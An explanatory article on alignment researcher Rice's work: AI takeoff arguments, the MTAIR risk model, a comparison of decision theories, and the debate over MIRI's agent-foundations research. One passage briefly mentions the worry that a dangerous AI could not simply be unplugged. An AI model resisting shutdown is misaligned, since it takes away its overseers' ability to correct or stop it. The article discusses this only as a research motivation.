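A human develops from this genome and learns the rest from the environment, so 750 megabytes is one upper bound on the information people would have to build into an AI. *Secret sauce for intelligence* notes that the real figure should be much lower, because most DNA is junk and only some genes concern the brain. One respondent to Rice's source-code question made a "wild guess" that the settings specific to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, might come to a few kilobytes.

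The bound still leaves room for an enormous number of small insights, since 750 megabytes would be nearly 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. Even a much smaller program could be very hard to find. The environment also supplies a lot of information that the genome doesn't have to contain, and an AI would need some substitute for it. The calculation is evidence against the idea that intelligence requires an almost limitless amount of hand-written knowledge, but it doesn't show that a few big insights would be enough.

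### Why a secret sauce might not bring a sudden jump

Rice argues that takeoff could be continuous even if there is a secret sauce, as long as hardware is the bottleneck. Suppose researchers discover the right algorithm when it costs $1 billion a year to run one copy at human level. If the price halves every two years, a copy will cost about $1 million a year two decades later. In the meantime, people can run weaker versions and find uses for them, so the effects of the sudden discovery arrive gradually as computing gets cheaper. This would not hold if cheap hardware were already plentiful when the algorithm was discovered.

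Researchers might also need years of tinkering to make a big insight work well, or they might have already found the secret sauce without any jump. Rice adds that machines could discover it. Evolution produced human intelligence through blind search, so the automated search in AI training might do the same before any human understands the result.

Work on automating AI research weakens the hardware argument somewhat. Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly accelerate progress, even with a fixed amount of hardware. But that acceleration could come from thousands of small improvements, so it doesn't require a secret sauce or a missing gear. Forethought also cites evidence that AI systems could already beat human experts on some AI research tasks with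 a two-hour limit, while people did better with more time. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This looks more like a gradual increase in usefulness than Rice's step from IQ 30 to IQ 35. A threshold could still lie ahead, perhaps when AI takes over the last part of the research that needs a person.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project

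Some of Rice's material on takeoff went into the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI and how they depend on one another. According to the project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and built a software version that can include probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the work. Rice was a collaborator and co-wrote "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence", published on LessWrong on 20 August 2021, which follows the introduction in the team's series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*.

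The chapter is about how hard it will be to improve AI further once it reaches roughly human level, and whether the difficulty will then rise rapidly. It draws on human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the brain. The genome and von Neumann arguments appear in the part on the brain, where the team credits Rice's two notes for several of its links. The team doesn't say who wrote which passages, so Rice's exact share is unclear.

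To combine the analogies, the team uses a naive Bayes classifier, a method that treats each piece of evidence as independent once the answer is known. As an invented example, suppose that easy and hard improvements start out equally likely, and that the neocortex has a 60 per cent chance of having a uniform design if improvements are easy and a 40 per cent chance if they are hard. Learning that the design is uniform raises the probability of easy improvements from 50 to 60 per cent. A second piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 69 per cent, or odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1.

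This method separates whether a claim about the brain is true from how much it would tell us about AI, two questions that are easy to confuse. Its weakness is that it assumes the claims are independent. If a uniform neocortex and von Neumann's abilities both reflect the same fact about brains, the model counts that fact twice.

One reader objected to how the chapter uses machine learning as evidence. The reader argued that someone who thinks the crucial insight has already happened would expect today's systems to improve easily, while someone who thinks it is still to come might regard those systems as a dead end, like trying to reach the moon by climbing taller trees, and still expect a fast takeoff. A team member replied that a later chapter would treat the different routes separately, and mentioned the missing gear as one way to get a jump without a breakthrough.

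## Analysis of the dispute over MIRI's research

The idea of a secret sauce for intelligence is closely related to an old argument about MIRI's research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD). HRAD is a research programme on the theory of reasoning and agency that MIRI proposed and mainly pursued. Supporters thought it was the most important technical work in AI alignment, while critics thought other approaches were much more promising. Rice tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about, first in a LessWrong post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), and then with the researcher David Manheim in a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022).

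According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, people need to know how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers didn't foresee. The usual mathematical models of a rational agent aren't much help, because many assume that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs and affects the world only through a few well-defined channels. A real AI system would be a physical part of the world it reasons about, and would have limited time to think. It might know the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure of the trillionth digit of pi, which is an example of logical uncertainty. HRAD researchers look for models that work without such assumptions about the agent.

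### Rice's comparison of decision theories

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, is a large part of HRAD. A standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, the person should take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Under evidential decision theory, the person should take only the closed box, because people who do that usually find $1 million in it.

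MIRI researchers and other writers on LessWrong developed several theories that also recommend taking one box, but for a different reason. The predictor's forecast depends on how the person reasons, so the person should ask what would follow if that reasoning led to a different answer. Writers on LessWrong call this a logical counterfactual. Rice had read a lot about these theories and was still "highly confused" about how they differed, so in March 2019 Rice sorted them by three features in *Comparison of decision theories* (2019):

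| Theory | What the agent chooses | Does it update on what it sees? | Type of counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An action | Yes | Causal |
| Evidential | An action | Yes | Conditional probability |
| Timeless | An action | Yes | Logical |
| Updateless, first version | An action | No | Logical |
| Updateless, version 1.1 | A policy | No | Logical |

A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might observe. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares have written about, comes in two versions that match the last two rows. All the theories score an option in roughly the same way, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

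score(option) = Σ value(outcome) × P(outcome, given the option)

Timeless and updateless decision theories differ in what counts as an option and in how the agent works out the probabilities. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the person for $100. On heads, it pays the person $1 million, but only if they would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Someone who follows timeless decision theory sees that they can no longer get the million and refuses to pay. Someone who follows an updateless theory reasons as if the coin had not yet landed. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing, so they pay.

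The two updateless versions give different results when an agent has to coordinate with a copy of itself. Suppose the copies are numbered 1 and 2, can't communicate, and win a prize only if one says "A" and the other says "B". Under the first version, both say "A" and lose. Under version 1.1, they can both adopt the policy "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2".

Rice didn't claim any of this was new. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that the three types of counterfactual matched how people talked, but were loose clusters rather than finished theories. He added that there was no accepted account of what a logical counterfactual is. Three of the five rows depend on that idea, so outsiders understandably wondered whether an engineer could ever use this work.

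Years later, a reader noticed a problem in a formula that Rice had quoted from another paper. The left side was an action and the right side was a policy. Rice thought the reader was probably right and that the paper's notation might have caused the original confusion.

### The criticism from Dewey and Ngo

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a long assessment of HRAD in 2017. He gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI, assuming that the research matured and that people did little other alignment work. He lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent after accounting for other alignment work.

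Dewey mainly worried that he couldn't find a case where anyone had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to design or fix a real AI system. AIXI, a formula for an agent with unlimited computing power, was the closest existing thing to HRAD, and it didn't seem to have been much use in practice. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about HRAD, and Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He still wanted someone to fund some HRAD, partly because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it.

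Nate Soares of MIRI replied that HRAD was supposed to help with many kinds of failure at once by improving people's general understanding of AI. He compared this to the way Bayesian probability helps people justify methods in machine learning. Soares wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed about the value of such insights or had just miscommunicated.

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to name the underlying disagreement. He called it "realism about rationality", meaning the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation. Biologists can't do the same for the fitness of an organism, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that people who liked HRAD expected intelligence to have a simple theory, and he was sceptical. (He has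 since changed his mind "dramatically" and now holds something very close to the view he was criticising.)

The phrase "realism about rationality" caught on, but it didn't settle much of the dispute. Demski said that he didn't believe in a "true rationality out there in the world" either. He worked on the theory of agents because he was still confused about agency, and he thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless while people were that confused. If Demski could reject realism about rationality and still think the research was vital, Ngo hadn't found the claim that would change people's minds about the larger question.

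Rice kept working notes on the problem in *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Rice's personal wiki. The title includes "something like" because people disagreed even about what the dispute was. Rice tried to identify each critic's position. Perhaps Ngo thought that a mathematical theory of rationality was impossible, whereas Rohin Shah thought that having one wouldn't help. Dewey could have held either view. Rice also wondered whether the real source of confusion was the meaning of "precise".

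### Three cases for HRAD

Rice's post of 22 June 2020 begins by distinguishing precise theories from imprecise ones. Rice calls a theory precise if it still holds when people build two or more further layers on top of it, and imprecise if it supports one layer at most. Rice gives physics and pure mathematics as examples of precise knowledge, and economics and psychology as examples of imprecise knowledge.

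The idea came from Shah. Engineers can use physics to make transistors, transistors to make processors and processors to run software, and the software still works. A rough theory of psychology wouldn't stay reliable over that many steps. Rice applied the same thinking to HRAD, which involves two steps, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this definition, an imprecise theory won't extend to AGI.

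Rice also separated two things that a theory of rationality might let people do, using a distinction from Demski. One is to build an agent from the ground up, by whatever method is safest. The other is to take any agent at all, including one that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands, and predict roughly what it will do. If P(x) means "we can understand and predict how x will act in a satisfying way", the two goals are:

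- Building: there exists an x such that P(x).
- Predicting: for all x, P(x).

Building needs only one success, and the builders get to choose it. Predicting has to work for every system that anyone might make.

The post then sets out three arguments for making HRAD the top priority. Rice only numbered them, but the 2022 paper calls them deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

The deconfusion case for HRAD is that it makes people less confused about matters such as logical uncertainty, which helps developers foresee, notice and fix safety problems. It doesn't have to produce a precise theory to do this. Rice quoted several people at MIRI who had written similar things, but noted that they also seemed to say different things elsewhere. The crux is whether an imprecise theory can help align AI, which Shah doubted. A critic could also accept that confusion is dangerous but think iterated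 amplification is a better way to reduce it, in which case the disagreement is about iterated amplification.

The precise specification case is that HRAD will produce a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. People at MIRI sometimes compared their work to that of Turing, Shannon and Maxwell, who all produced precise mathematical theories. Shah and Paul Christiano seemed to doubt that anyone could find such a theory, Christiano because the details of good reasoning may be messy. Dewey seemed to doubt that the theory would help even if someone found it, because applying it might take far too much computing power.

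The prediction case requires a theory that can analyse any agent, so its crux is whether such a theory can exist. Rice mostly didn't believe that MIRI was doing the research for this reason, but thought some critics might believe it was.

Rice described the three cases without endorsing any of them. In the post, "I think we are in this world" means only that Rice thinks people at MIRI accept that case and that the dispute is about it. One reader, Ben Pace, said the headings had confused him. Rice also set aside the milder view that HRAD is interesting and worth some effort, because people weren't arguing about it.

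### The combined claim

Rice joined the three cases into one logical formula. HRAD deserves to be the top priority if:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

| Letter | Claim |
|---|---|
| A | Research on making machine learning safe is not promising |
| B | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI |
| C | People can find a precise theory of rationality |
| D | People can use a precise theory of rationality to help align AGI |
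| E | People can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent |

B is the deconfusion case, C and D together are precise specification, and E is prediction. In the worst case, two people would have to settle all five claims before they knew whether HRAD deserved priority. Rice gives an example in which A is true, B is false, C is true and D is false:

true and (false or (true and false) or E)
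= true and (false or false or E)
= E

After four agreements, the answer still depends on E. But if A and B are true, the formula is true and nobody needs to discuss the rest. So Rice asked supporters and critics to say which case they had in mind. If everyone chose deconfusion, for instance, they could ignore C, D and E.

This improves on arguing about realism because it explains how people could talk past each other for years. Dewey could attack D while a supporter defended B, and neither would be wrong. But the formula has a gap. Someone who thinks a precise theory of rationality wouldn't help to align AGI would probably say the same about a theory that predicts any agent. The formula pairs C with D to cover that doubt, but it includes no similar claim for E.

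It also treats every claim as either true or false, although Dewey's objections were mostly about probabilities. He thought HRAD had about one chance in ten of being very helpful, and that this was enough to justify some funding.

### How people replied

Manheim liked the post but thought its definition of precision was wrong. He argued that each new layer loses some accuracy, however good the underlying theory, and that a theory is precise when people can tell how much they are losing. He gave the example of economics, where the assumption that people are perfectly rational is false, but economists can estimate roughly how far off it is and still use it. Behavioural economics describes people more realistically, but nobody can work out how its errors add up across an economy. This seems right, and it suggests that Rice's count of layers is a symptom of precision rather than a definition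 of it.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought deconfusion and precise specification both sounded approximately right. He expected mathematics to also improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning and show that some of their concepts were wrong. He didn't think anyone could have a theory that predicts any agent's behavior in the critical period when AGI is new. Bensinger hadn't checked his answer with MIRI's researchers. Their views differed, so Rice's request for a single official case may have been impossible to meet.

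John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, was mainly working towards the prediction case that Rice had nearly dismissed. He expected the problem to be directly solvable and thought that solving it would be enough to make this kind of research the top priority, though the research could also deserve that place for other reasons. He later explained that he meant "predictive" in the sense that statistical mechanics is predictive. Physicists could in principle calculate a gas's behaviour from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice they need a theory of large numbers of particles to predict much of interest.

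Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of alignment, thought prediction was too ambitious. She cited Rice's theorem (named after the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice), which implies that no general method can determine how every program will behave, so people would need to put some limits on how the agent works. This is a good objection to the literal "for all x", but less of a problem for Wentworth, who could succeed with a theory that covers only the sorts of agents people are likely to build.

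Shah summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*. He took from it that people at MIRI mostly believed in deconfusion and precise specification, and that critics, "particularly me", doubted both. He thought a precise mathematical theory was unlikely, and that a looser one probably wouldn't generalise well enough to reveal anything important about the AI systems people were building.

In a separate comment, Shah made an exception. People used to say that if an AI became dangerous, someone could just unplug it. Shah thought that explaining why this might not work was important and useful deconfusion. But that explanation is directly about AGI, so it is only one step away from a real system, and his impression was that current HRAD work was further away. Ngo's position was similar in some ways. He was very keen on deconfusion, but wanted researchers to achieve it through more cognitive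 science and less logic.

Another commenter objected to Rice starting with HRAD and asking how it could lead to aligned AI. The commenter preferred to start with whatever research will still be missing when mainstream researchers build AGI. In this view, HRAD might be the best bet because it is likely to be part of what's missing and few others are doing it. It wouldn't have to solve alignment alone. Rice's formula doesn't handle this argument well because it has no variable for how neglected the research is.

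### What the 2022 paper changed

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects meant to improve the long-term future, paid for work on the paper, and Manheim became Rice's co-author. Rice and Manheim named the three cases and added the milder view that Rice had previously left out, which they called incidental utility. They also collected objections to each argument:

| Argument | What HRAD would do | Main objections |
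|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Produce something useful for AI safety, without being the top priority | It could do harm by speeding up AI progress |
| Deconfusion | Clear up confusion about agency that would otherwise make alignment hopeless | Other research may clear it up better, and an imprecise theory is too many steps from a real system |
| Precise specification | Provide a theory exact enough to build an aligned AI | The theory may not exist, or may not help |
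| Prediction | Provide a theory that predicts any AI system | The theory may not exist, or may not help |

The objection to incidental utility also applies to the other arguments. It came from Wei Dai, who had given it as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. Dai is also the paper's example of someone who makes the incidental utility argument. He thought decision theory could help people understand how an AI system might fail because it makes decisions in a flawed way, but he didn't claim that it mattered more than other research. The two views are compatible, since work can be useful for safety and still do more harm than good overall.

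Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument. They also found no objections aimed specifically at it, because the distinction between building and predicting was so recent. Earlier critics had argued against precise theories in general, and Dewey's criticism could apply to either.

The new formula adds one condition at the front, that AI safety matters at all. This covers the objection of sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that people clever enough to build advanced AI would also be clever enough to test it. The rest of the formula is the same, and E is still not paired with another condition, even though Rice and Manheim mention in the text that a theory for predicting any agent might not help.

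The paper makes HRAD harder to defend in one respect. Rice's post had described supporters as thinking that people would be "likely to screw up alignment" without this research. In the paper, every argument except incidental utility includes the claim that alignment would be impossible without it. Demski's "fairly hopeless" is close to "impossible", but Soares's comparison with Bayesian methods in machine learning is a much weaker claim.

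The paper also kept the definition of precision almost word for word, although Manheim had called it wrong. Rice and Manheim qualified it by writing that every simplification leaves something out, that usefulness is a matter of degree and that a theory can be more or less precise. They also suggested that success in economics would be a chain of theory from individual preferences through trade and markets to inflation and recessions. These additions leave out Manheim's original point that people should be able to measure what they lose at each step.

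Rice and Manheim didn't try to decide who was right, but they noticed that Dewey's criticism assumed HRAD would be irrelevant if someone built AGI before the research succeeded. The formula has no variable for timing, but timing became MIRI's own reason for giving up most of the work. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. According to MIRI's *Research* page, alignment research is now a fairly small part of its activities, and MIRI concentrates on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI.
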